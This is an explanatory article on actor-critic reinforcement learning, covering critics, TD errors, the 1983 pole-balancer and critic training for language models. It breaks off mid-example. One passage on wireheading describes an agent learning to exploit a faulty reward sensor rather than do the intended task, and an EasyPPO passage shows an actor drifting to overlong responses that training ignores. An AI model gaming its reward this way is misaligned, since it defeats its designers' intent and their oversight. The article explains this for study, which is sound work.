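# Actor-critic reinforcement learning and the opening it leaves for wireheading

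## What the reward, the critic and the actor each do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that grades the outcome. Actor-critic methods divide the learner into an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which learns to predict how much reward is still to come. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes the best-known early example, a program that learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Engineers have since used actor-critic methods to train game-playing programs and language models.

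### The vocabulary, and a corridor to try it on

The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. Barto's handbook article *Reinforcement Learning* describes their interaction as a sequence of time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's current state and chooses an action based on it. One step later, the agent receives a reward, a single real number, and enters a new state.

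A corridor with three cells, A, B and C from left to right, is small enough to work through by hand. The state is the cell the agent occupies. The two actions, left and right, each move the agent one cell, except that left in A leaves it in A. Going right from C takes the agent out of the corridor, which ends the episode (one complete run) and gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

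The actor in an actor-critic system is the policy, a rule for choosing actions that is usually expressed as probabilities. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell".

The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, fixes how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

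where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. In the corridor γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in A and goes right three times collects 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it first wastes a move by going left in A, the 1 arrives a step later and the return drops to 0.729. Only the discount makes dawdling costly in this corridor, since every route that reaches the exit earns the same undiscounted 1.

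γ determines how much later rewards count towards the agent's objective. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls the objective tactical when γ is 0 and strategic as γ approaches 1, using terms from the control theorist Paul Werbos. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent in A or B has no reason to prefer right to left, because both give a reward of 0. When γ is close to 1, a reward many steps away counts nearly as much as an immediate one.

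The value of a state is the average return an agent would get from it by following a given policy. For an agent that always goes right, C has a value of 1 because the next move brings the reward. B is one step further away and has a value of 0.9, and A has a value of 0.81. An agent that tosses a coin in every cell gets out eventually but takes longer on average, so all three values are lower.

| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to | Value, always going right | Value, tossing a coin |
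|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| B | A | C | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| C | B | the exit, reward 1 | 1 | 0.74 |

The last two columns describe the same corridor and differ only in the actor's behaviour. A cell's value therefore depends on how the actor behaves, so the values the critic should predict change as the actor improves.

### Why late reward is a problem

Two of the three moves that take the agent from A to the exit earn no immediate reward. An agent that wanders for twenty steps before reaching the exit receives a single reward of 1 at the end, which does not show which of the twenty moves helped. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal describe in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* how Arthur Samuel encountered it in the 1950s with his checkers program. When the program captured three pieces in one turn, the rules behind that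 move clearly deserved credit. The hard part was finding the decisions, some turns earlier, that had set up the capture.

Even an immediate reward gives the agent limited feedback. It grades what the agent did but doesn't show what would have been better. As Barto stresses, the agent has to find that out by trying alternatives and comparing their rewards. In supervised learning, the training examples come with correct answers, so the learner gets an error that points towards the answer it should have given.

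The critic turns delayed reward into immediate feedback. Once it has learned that C is worth more than B, a move from B to C can count as progress even though the reward for that move is 0. The actor can then keep learning tactically, from the signal that directly follows its action. Because that signal includes a prediction of all later reward, the behaviour the actor learns serves the strategic objective. Barto describes reinforcement learning as two kinds of learning at once, because the system improves both its behaviour and the feedback that its behaviour depends on.

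The critic predicts rewards that depend on actions the agent has yet to choose. Barto explains that this is possible because situations recur, so a prediction is a recollection of what followed last time. The critic's input must therefore be rich enough to tell apart situations with different futures. Where the same situation leads to different outcomes, the critic's target is their average. To keep the explanation manageable, Barto also assumes that the policy stays fixed while the critic learns about it. In a working system the policy doesn't stay fixed for long, because the system is meant to change it, so in practice the critic is always somewhat out of date.

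### One turn of the loop

Suppose that, partway through training, the actor still goes left or right with equal probability and the critic scores A at 0.4, B at 0.5 and C at 0.7. The agent is in B.

1. The agent observes its state, B.
2. The actor draws an action from its probabilities. Say it draws right.
3. The environment moves the agent to C, and the reward signal reads 0.
4. The critic compares what it now expects with what it expected before. The reward plus the discounted score of C comes to 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, against the 0.5 it had given B, and the difference of 0.13 is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.
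5. Both parts update. The critic moves its score for B up a little, and the actor raises the probability of going right in B.

The loop then starts again from C. If the actor had drawn left in step 2, the agent would have landed in A, the comparison would have been negative, and left would have become less likely in B. The reward is 0 in either case, so only the critic's scores distinguish the two moves. This makes the method attractive, but it also makes the accuracy of the scores important.

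### Where the reward comes from

The critic receives the reward and learns to predict it, although people new to the term often think it issues the reward. In the corridor, the reward of 1 comes from the exit, for example from a sensor on the door or a line in the simulation's code. If the critic scored C at 50, the reward at the exit would still be 1. The inflated score would mislead the actor until enough rewards of 1 had brought the score back down.

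The confusion comes partly from the older literature. In Barto's diagram, the box marked "critic" has two components. A fixed critic assigns a reward to whatever the agent senses, using a rule that learning does not change and that, in an animal, is set by evolution. An adaptive critic learns to predict the discounted sum of the rewards that the fixed critic will assign. Current usage calls the fixed critic's output the reward signal and keeps the word "critic" for the component that learns. Some writers use the word even more narrowly. In a passage from their 2018 textbook, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto do not count a value function as a critic if it serves only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to steady the actor's updates. They require a critic to bootstrap, which means learning from its own later predictions in place of rewards not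 yet observed.

On Barto's account, the critic is inside the animal, and so is part of the environment that the actor acts on. He also warns against picturing the actor as the whole animal, with the critic outside it. Similarly, a machine's reward signal comes from outside the actor, but the sensor or program that produces it may well be in the same robot or on the same computer.

The distinction between reward and prediction matters because the critic keeps training on incoming rewards, which tends to correct wrong predictions, but nothing in the loop corrects a wrong reward. If the exit sensor in the corridor developed a fault and also fired in A, a perfectly accurate critic would learn to score A highly, and the actor would learn to stay there. It is called wireheading when the agent's own actions interfere with the process that produces the reward. The designer wanted the agent to leave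 the corridor, but that goal affects learning only so far as the reward signal captures it.

### The pole-balancing system of 1983

The word "neuronlike" in the title of the 1983 paper reflects the idea's origin in A. Harry Klopf's proposal that a single neuron is a goal-seeking device, which adjusts itself to receive more of some inputs and fewer of others. Barto and his associates at the University of Massachusetts set out to build and simulate components of that kind. As a test, they used a control problem from BOXES, an earlier learning program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers.

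A cart with a pole hinged on top runs along a short track. At regular intervals, the controller reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It has no model of the physics. Following Michie and Chambers, the Massachusetts group divided the range of possible readings into 162 regions, or boxes, each treated as one state. A trial ends when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart reaches the end of the track.

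Politis and Licata rebuilt the system the same year at a research institute in Michigan and described its workings in full in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (1983). The reward signal is −1 at the moment of failure and 0 at all other times. The return can therefore never rise above 0, and the best the controller can do is delay failure so that the −1 is discounted more. With the corridor's discount of 0.9, a failure on the next step gives a return of −1, and a failure on the twentieth step gives about −0.14.

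The actor in this system is the associative search element, or ASE. It holds one weight for each box. To choose a push it takes the weight of the current box, adds random noise, and pushes right if the sum is zero or more and left if it is negative. While the weights are small the noise decides, so the controller tries both directions; as the weights grow the noise matters less. The critic is the adaptive critic element, or ACE. It also holds one number per box, from which it computes a prediction p of the discounted signal to come, and it sends the ASE the quantity

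r(t) + γp(t) − p(t − 1)

which is the comparison from step 4 of the corridor. This quantity then changes the weights of the boxes that the cart and pole have lately passed through, in proportion to a fading record of how recently the controller acted in each box and which way it pushed. That record, the eligibility trace, gives the latest pushes most of the credit or blame.

Without the ACE, the ASE receives a signal only when the pole falls or the cart runs out of track. Politis and Licata saw the drawback of this in BOXES, which also learned only from failures. As such a controller improves, it fails less often and so learns more slowly. With the ACE, a move from a dangerous box to a safer one produces a positive signal in the middle of a trial.

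The effect on performance was large. According to Rosen and colleagues, the 1983 system balanced the pole for over 60,000 time steps before its hundredth trial ended. Politis and Licata report that BOXES, in the Massachusetts group's simulation, averaged about 4,000 steps after about 100 trials. The clearest evidence that the critic caused the improvement comes from a 1987 rerun, in which Rosen and colleagues gave each system ten runs of 100 trials. By the end, the ASE alone lasted an average of 1,578 steps, while the ASE with the ACE lasted 131,297, about eighty times as long. Rosen and colleagues had no reason to favor the critic, since they were promoting a rival method, which rewarded the controller for returning to a box it had already visited without failing. The better version of that method lasted about three times as long as the ASE with the ACE.

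The exact step counts are less reliable than the comparison. Politis and Licata found an error in the Massachusetts program. When they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single interval between readings, and the controller could not learn at all. They then lengthened the simulated pole from 0.25 metres to 10 and left the other settings unchanged. With the longer pole the controller learned well, and in a typical run it passed 10,000 steps in its 28th trial, having visited only 78 of the 162 boxes. When they increased the interval between readings to 0.2 seconds, learning failed again. So the method worked when it was rebuilt independently, but how long the pole stays up depends a good deal on the simulated physics and on how often the controller acts.

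Politis and Licata also noticed that a trained controller keeps rocking the cart back and forth inside the limits, repeating the same cycle of boxes, instead of bringing the pole to rest. Some rocking is unavoidable when every push has full force, but the reward doesn't distinguish a gentle sway from a violent one, since both earn 0 until something fails. An engineer who wanted a steady pole would have had to reward steadiness.

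All of this was done in simulation. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, a 1992 report, describes the move to physical equipment. It concludes that controllers of this kind suit only small problems, which other methods would probably handle better, and that harder problems would need a more powerful learning scheme.

In *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*, published online in December 2020, the three inventors, Barto, Sutton and Anderson, recount how the project came about and what influenced it, and explain where the name "eligibility trace" came from. They think the main contributions of their 1983 paper have eclipsed other noteworthy things in it, and they add some cautions for future research. The 1983 abstract also looked beyond pole-balancing. In it, Barto and colleagues argued that a single element inside a larger adaptive network faces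 a learning problem at least as difficult as their version of that task.

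## Training the critic to score states

In the turn of the loop worked through above, the critic moved its score for B "up a little" after the agent reached C. A single rule fixes how much:

new score = old score + step size × (target − old score)

The step size, a number between 0 and 1, sets what share of the gap the critic closes in one update. The target is an estimate of the state's true value, which is unknown during training. Much of critic training depends on where that estimate comes from.

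### The observed return or the next prediction

One option is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent collected from that state onwards, which is called a Monte Carlo target. A state's value is by definition the average of such returns, so the target is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many episodes. A single return can still be far off, because it depends on every move the agent made afterwards. For example, the agent that tosses a coin in each cell may leave from B in two moves, for a return of 0.9, or in ten, for a return of 0.39. Its returns from B average 0.52, with a standard deviation of about 0.29.

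The other option is to bootstrap from the critic's own score for the next state. Barto derives this target from a property of correct predictions. Written out, the value of the present state is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

and the bracket on the right is the value of the next state. Correct scores therefore satisfy

score now = reward + γ × score next

at every step, or on average where chance plays a part. The converse also holds, though it is less obvious: scores that satisfy the equation everywhere must be correct. The TD error from step 4 of the loop, reward + γ × score next − score now, is the amount by which two neighbouring scores fail to satisfy it.

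With the reward plus the discounted next score as the target, the update rule becomes

new score = old score + step size × TD error

For the coin-tossing agent in B, a critic with correct scores for A and C gets a target of 0.39 or 0.66, depending on the coin. The target's standard deviation is 0.14, less than half that of the Monte Carlo target, because the scores for A and C already average over everything that might happen later. Early in training, however, those scores are wrong, and their error carries over into B's target as the bias introduced by bootstrapping.

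Barto explains that one wrong prediction can correct another because the target includes a reward the agent has actually received, which the old prediction lacked. He compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind" and adds that it converges to the correct predictions under fairly general conditions. It also needs little memory, since the critic has to remember only the previous step rather than the whole episode.

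### Three passes through the corridor

Suppose the agent always goes right, the step size is 0.5 and all three scores start at 0. On the first pass, the moves from A to B and from B to C produce no TD error, because the reward and both states' scores are 0. The move out of C earns a reward of 1 against a prediction of 0, so the TD error is 1 and C's score rises to 0.5.

On the second pass, B's target becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its score rises halfway there, to 0.225, and C's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A's score first changes on the third pass, when its target becomes 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 and its score rises to about 0.10.

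| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass one | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass two | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass three | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With bootstrapped targets, the reward's effect on the value estimates spreads back one cell per pass. With Monte Carlo targets, it reaches every cell on the first pass, and after three passes the same step size would give estimates of 0.71, 0.79 and 0.875. Monte Carlo works much better here because an agent that always goes right gets the same return every time, so bootstrapping has no noise to remove and only adds bias.

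### Mixtures of the two

A critic can also observe k rewards and then bootstrap:

k-step target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × score of the state k steps ahead

Critics are usually trained on a weighted average of all the k-step targets. In the formula given in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the k-step target has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a parameter between 0 and 1, and the full observed return gets the remaining weight. The average reduces to the one-step target at λ = 0 and to the observed return at λ = 1.

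On the second pass, the critic scores B at 0 and C at 0.5. Cell A's one-step target is therefore 0, its two-step target is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, and its full return is 0.81. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the blended target is about 0.30. A's score would have started rising one pass earlier than it did with one-step targets.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys reinforcement learning for language models and finds that nearly all methods default to Monte Carlo credit assignment, leaving bootstrapping largely unexplored. In the standard set-up it describes, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The reward typically arrives only at the end, and γ is usually 1. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value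 of a half-written response is the probability that it will end up correct.

With λ below 1, the final reward is multiplied by λ for every token it travels back, so little of it reaches the early tokens of a long response. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out that the common default of 0.95 comes from games and simulated robots, where rewards accumulate along the way. At that setting, a token 200 places before the end of a written solution would receive less than one part in 28,000 of the final reward, and the rest of its target would come from the critic's own estimates. Yuan and colleagues therefore train the critic with λ at 1 and keep a lower λ for the actor's updates. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) instead sets λ to 0 for a language model and stresses that this requires an accurate critic.

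### How to check a critic

The standard measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − score) / Var(return)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that gives every state the same score, and it has no lower limit. After pass three in the corridor, the critic ranks the cells correctly, yet its explained variance, with each cell counted once, is about −8.5. It is this low because the critic's errors, which range from 0.125 to 0.71, vary much more than the true returns, which lie between 0.81 and 1. A critic that scored every state 0.3 too high would still get 1, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the variance of the errors.

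*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses both explained variance and AUC to evaluate the critic. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It measures only the ranking, while explained variance indicates how much noise the critic would remove from the actor's updates.

A high explained variance can be misleading. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, measured it against a bootstrapped target with λ at 0.99 and found that it rose quickly towards 1 while training stayed unstable. The target contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the figure largely measured the critic's agreement with itself. It became reasonable once they used the observed reward as the target. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cautions against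 comparing training runs, because each run measures the critic on its own actor's responses, and a higher figure may only mean that those responses have become easier to predict. Even a real improvement guarantees little about the actor, because the critic predicts the current actor's reward and can do so accurately when the actor is bad. In runs from *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance was above 0.95 after the reward had already collapsed.

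A more direct check is to let the actor continue many times from an intermediate state and compare the critic's score with the average reward, which estimates the state's value by definition. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 8 continuations from each of 9 states in 16 responses, in which a new type of critic cut the squared error by more than half. Eight continuations give only a rough average, though. If the true chance of success is one half, the average has a standard error of 0.18.

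Nobody does this routinely because it takes so much computation. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each point, stopping when the estimate was precise enough. Checking one critic this way took at least 155,000 continuations, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

Both kinds of check use the reward signal as ground truth, so a critic that accurately predicts the reward for behaviour the designer never wanted will pass them.

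### Value flattening

Li and colleagues used this much computation because they suspected that critics' scores did not reflect what happens within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on about 17,000 maths problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor-critic method most common in language-model training. The averages over fresh continuations often changed sharply from one point in a response to the next, for instance where the model made a mistake that it was unlikely to recover from. The critic's scores hardly changed, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. This pattern, which Li and colleagues call value flattening, appeared in both correct and incorrect responses and persisted throughout training.

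Li and colleagues reproduced the flattening in FrozenLake, a small test environment in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice towards a goal without falling into a hole. The return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so each square's value is the probability of reaching the goal from there, and the critic's scores can be compared with the true values. When they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's scores became smoother and less accurate. A larger grid probably also gives the critic less practice on each square, so undertraining may account for part of the effect. Still, the experiment shows that flattening also occurs outside language tasks.

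#### Where the flatness comes from

Their first explanation is a piece of algebra. With a single reward R at the end and Monte Carlo targets, every token in a response has the same target, R. Write v for the critic's score at each of the T tokens and v̄ for the average of those scores. The squared loss then splits exactly in two:

average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The first term pulls the average score towards the outcome. The second is the variance of the scores within the response, which the loss penalizes whatever the outcome. Suppose the critic scores three states at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the response is correct. The loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. If the critic had given all three states 0.5, the loss would have been 0.25, even if the chance of success really rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

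The loss is still minimized when each state's score equals its true value, because promising states turn up more often in responses that succeed, so over enough data their average target is higher. But the penalty matters because a real critic learns from limited batches and can't adjust each state separately.

The second explanation is that neighbouring states in a response differ by only one token, so the critic's network represents them almost identically. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of the updates from different tokens and found that it was high throughout training and fell with the distance between tokens. Thousands of neighbouring tokens therefore repeat much the same update, and their scores tend to move together.

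#### Training on three states per response

Li and colleagues' remedy, which they call SP³O, is to apply the critic's loss at only a few, widely separated states. It uses the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and adds one at 95% when the response reaches 6,144 tokens. The critic still scores every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same.

The critic's squared error, measured against fresh continuations, fell by 36% at the 30% point of the response, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. SP³O trains the critic on these same points, so the figures may overstate the improvement, although a separate comparison of the critic's gradients showed an improvement throughout the response. As training went on, ordinary PPO critics got better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but their scores varied less and less within each response, whereas both measures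 improved with SP³O.

The trained models also scored higher. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven maths tests and six general reasoning tests. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a rival method, has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Model and tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 17.95 | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
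| Qwen3-4B-Base, general | 19.26 | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 23.58 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general | 38.21 | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The gain over PPO in maths is about 8 points for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger one. On a few tests, the larger model did slightly worse than with PPO or GRPO. It is still unclear whether the method would help models as large as commercial ones.

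Li and colleagues also varied the number and placement of the training points. Three, four or eight points worked well, while sixteen or sixty-four gave results close to ordinary PPO. Placement mattered at least as much. Three points at random positions scored 36.59% in maths, slightly below PPO's 37.60%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that spacing matters, but neither spacing nor the variance penalty quite explains the gap, because three random points in a response of several thousand tokens usually lie hundreds of tokens apart and reduce the penalty just as three fixed points do. Covering the end of the response seems to matter in its own right, since adding the point at 95% cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.33% to 1.12%.

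*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness, but the two papers share six authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the critic's score moved in the same direction as the average over fresh continuations. The directions matched 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, the model wrote a correct step and then a false claim, which cut its chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's score rose by 0.036.

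The proposed remedy changes how the critic produces its output. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the token's probability in responses that go on to succeed, divided by its probability in those that fail. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the new critic produces one number per token, keeps a running total and converts the total into a probability. PPO with this critic scored 7.0 points higher in maths on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher on Qwen3-8B-Base. But in a controlled comparison with the actor held fixed, the new critic got the direction right 52.71% of the time, against 50.70% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Unless this difference widens considerably when the actor is also learning, part of the benefit must have another source.

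### Training the critic before the actor

Bad starting scores can do damage before the critic has had time to learn. In PPO, a model's answers often get shorter and worse as soon as training begins. Yuan and colleagues traced this failure to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is a network trained to grade finished responses. A reward model gives unfinished responses low scores, and the earlier the response is cut off, the lower the score. When it is used as a critic, its scores therefore rise as the text grows, and each token looks like an improvement. These spurious gains add up along the response and favour the earliest tokens most, which pushes the actor towards short answers. The actual reward in these experiments came from a program that checked the final answer and did not favour short responses.

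The solution is to freeze the actor, have it generate responses, and train the critic on their observed returns until the critic's error levels off. The actor starts learning only after that. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Standard PPO solved 5.6% of the problems. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4%, and adding separate λ values for the actor and critic raised it to 41.9%. When they allowed responses twice as long, the full method solved 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO.

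Too much pretraining can lead to worse results. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, critics with 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining led to scores of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest run overfitted. The choice of data may matter more than the amount. A critic pretrained only on the initial actor's responses has not been trained on the kind of responses a better actor will write. *S3AC* (2026) describes a critic pretrained on responses from several actors of different strengths. Early on, it had a higher explained variance than a critic pretrained only on the initial actor's responses. The second critic gradually caught up in accuracy, but the actor trained with the first learned faster and finished better.

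A critic that starts badly can also catch up if it learns faster than the actor. In *T1* (2026), a paper on models that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the actor's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11. Qi and colleagues, however, found no benefit from warming up the critic on a small set of problems.

### Showing the critic the answer

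The finished system doesn't need its critic, so during training the critic can use information that the actor never gets. Such a critic is called privileged. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fill in a Sudoku grid one cell at a time and gave the critic the solved grid. This critic can tell whether a half-filled grid is still on track by comparing it with the solution, while an ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle first.

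The extra information must not depend on the token that the critic is helping to judge. A reference answer is safe because it stays the same whatever the model writes. The reward for the response is unsafe because a critic given it could predict the outcome perfectly at every token, and the actor would have no difference between reward and prediction to learn from. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, a critic shown the whole response and its reward reached zero training error, but its scores on new data had zero correlation with those of a sound critic.

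In all four of Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, the privileged critic led to higher reward than an ordinary one. The gains in reward and explained variance were both largest on Sudoku. In one experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic saw the model's three other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, instead of a reference answer. The critic was slightly worse than a simple group average without this information and better with it. The experiments compared only training reward, so they don't show how well the models would do on unfamiliar problems, and each method was run just two or three times.

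Qi and colleagues got mixed results on unfamiliar problems. With 1,460 training problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but performance on a separate set of AIME problems peaked earlier and then declined. With about 40,300 problems, it improved both learning and AIME performance. On open-ended tasks, where a second language model graded each response against a list of criteria, showing the critic those criteria raised explained variance but did not change the actor's performance.

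### Making the critic's task well defined

Qi and colleagues traced much of the instability they found to the way the critic was set up to score states. They began with 1,460 problems that their model could already solve, so any failure to reach nearly full reward had to come from the training method. Then they changed one component at a time. A standard critic can output any number, and theirs produced scores well outside the range from 0 to 1, even though all possible rewards fell within it. Restricting the critic's output to that range stabilized training. In the corridor, such a limit would rule out a score of 50 for C from the start. Training the critic on Monte Carlo targets brought a further improvement. The complete recipe also includes changes to the actor's updates.

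On the larger problem set and on two models with 30 billion parameters, the recipe beat a strong critic-based method that rescaled the actor's learning signal in every batch and had no output limit. For one of the larger models, that older method stopped improving after about 100 steps. The recipe also matched or exceeded a method without a critic. That method sampled 16 responses to each prompt, while the recipe sampled one response to each of 16 times as many prompts. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the methods by number of responses leaves out the computation and memory the critic uses.

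The choice of training data can unintentionally change what the critic learns to predict. Engineers often discard responses that hit the length limit, because the reward for an unfinished answer is a poor guide to its quality. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic trained without these responses learns to predict the average reward of only the responses that finish. If half of the responses to a prompt run over the limit and earn 0, and the rest average 0.8, the true value of the prompt is 0.4 but the critic learns 0.8. When the actor's updates also leave out the unfinished responses, nothing discourages the actor from running over the limit. In a run on programming problems, the average reward of finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%, and the overall reward stayed low. Zhou and colleagues therefore discard unfinished responses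 only when updating the actor.

The average squared size of a critic update depends on the critic's error plus the variance of the returns, so as the critic improves, prompts with erratic rewards come to dominate training. Zhou and colleagues also divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns, which evens out the influence of different prompts without changing the correct score. Together with smaller critic batches, this raised the best validation score over standard PPO by a relative 14.89% on programming, 2.28% on maths and 9.47% on search tasks. Each figure compares single runs, so the small gain in maths could easily be chance.

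## Teaching the actor from the critic's scores

Accurate scores are useful only if they change what the actor does. Suppose the corridor's actor stores two numbers for each cell, a preference for left and a preference for right, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of right = e^(preference for right) / (e^(preference for left) + e^(preference for right))

Equal preferences give right a probability of 0.5, and a preference for right that is 1 higher gives it 0.73. These preferences are the actor's parameters. A language model's parameters are the billions of weights in its neural network, but the model also ends with a softmax over all the tokens it could write next. Training the actor means changing its parameters to raise the average return.

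### From REINFORCE to the policy gradient theorem

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does this without a critic. It runs a whole episode and then, for each action the agent took, makes the change

parameter change = step size × return from that action onwards × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. Even a low return makes the action slightly more likely, but a high return makes it much more so. The gradient of the logarithm equals ∇π(a|s) divided by π(a|s), and this division keeps frequent actions from gaining probability merely because they are sampled more often.

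After a move to the right in the corridor, the gradient is 1 − π(right) for the right preference and −(1 − π(right)) for the left preference.

The policy gradient theorem explains why the rule works. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it in 1999 in this form:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

J is the average return from the starting state. The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. Q(s, a) is the action value, the average return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The actor improves by shifting probability towards actions with high values, with most weight given to the states it visits most.

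The formula is remarkable for a term it lacks. A change to the actor also changes which states it reaches, and the designer usually doesn't know how. One might therefore expect the gradient of d(s) to appear, but it doesn't. The proof begins with the value of a state, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a), and applies the product rule:

∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

The reward and the environment's response to an action don't depend on the actor's parameters, so ∇Q(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V at the next state. Substituting the same equation for ∇V at that state, and then at each later state, leaves one term of the form Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) for every state. Adding up these terms gives the theorem.

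Replacing ∇π(a|s) with π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions the actor draws. REINFORCE uses the observed return as an unbiased estimate of Q(s, a), so it follows the gradient on average. But its estimates are very noisy, and Sutton and colleagues remark that it learns much more slowly than methods that use a value function. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* that methods without a critic also estimate each new gradient independently of the earlier ones, so they don't accumulate knowledge from one policy to the next.

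### Subtracting a baseline

Returns in the corridor are never negative, so REINFORCE never makes an action less likely after trying it, even if the action was bad. The coin-tossing agent in B gets an average return of 0.66 after going right and 0.39 after going left. With a step size of 1, a typical right move raises the preference for right by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33, and a typical left move lowers it by 0.19. These changes mostly cancel, so the preference rises by an average of only 0.07 per visit.

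Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces this noise without changing the average update. The proof takes one line. The baseline's average contribution in state s is

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters. With B's value of 0.52 as the baseline, the typical right move is 0.14 above it and the typical left move 0.14 below. Both now raise the preference for right by 0.07. The average is the same as before, and the only remaining noise comes from what happens after the move.

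The proof requires b(s) to be the same for every action, so a baseline may use anything known before the agent acts but nothing that depends on the action. The privileged critics of the previous section could therefore use a reference answer but not the reward for the response. Even a very inaccurate baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it meets this requirement, but a poor choice can add noise. Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of the state's value, which a critic provides.

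### The advantage and one actor update

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive for actions that are better than the actor's average behaviour in that state and negative for worse ones. For the coin-tossing agent in B, the advantage is 0.14 for right and −0.14 for left. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting each update by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible noise. The true advantage is unknown, but when the critic's scores are correct, the TD error equals it on average. The TD error can therefore train both the critic and the actor.

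On the second of the three passes through the corridor, the critic scored B at 0 and C at 0.5. Suppose the actor has equal preferences for its actions in B and happens to go right.

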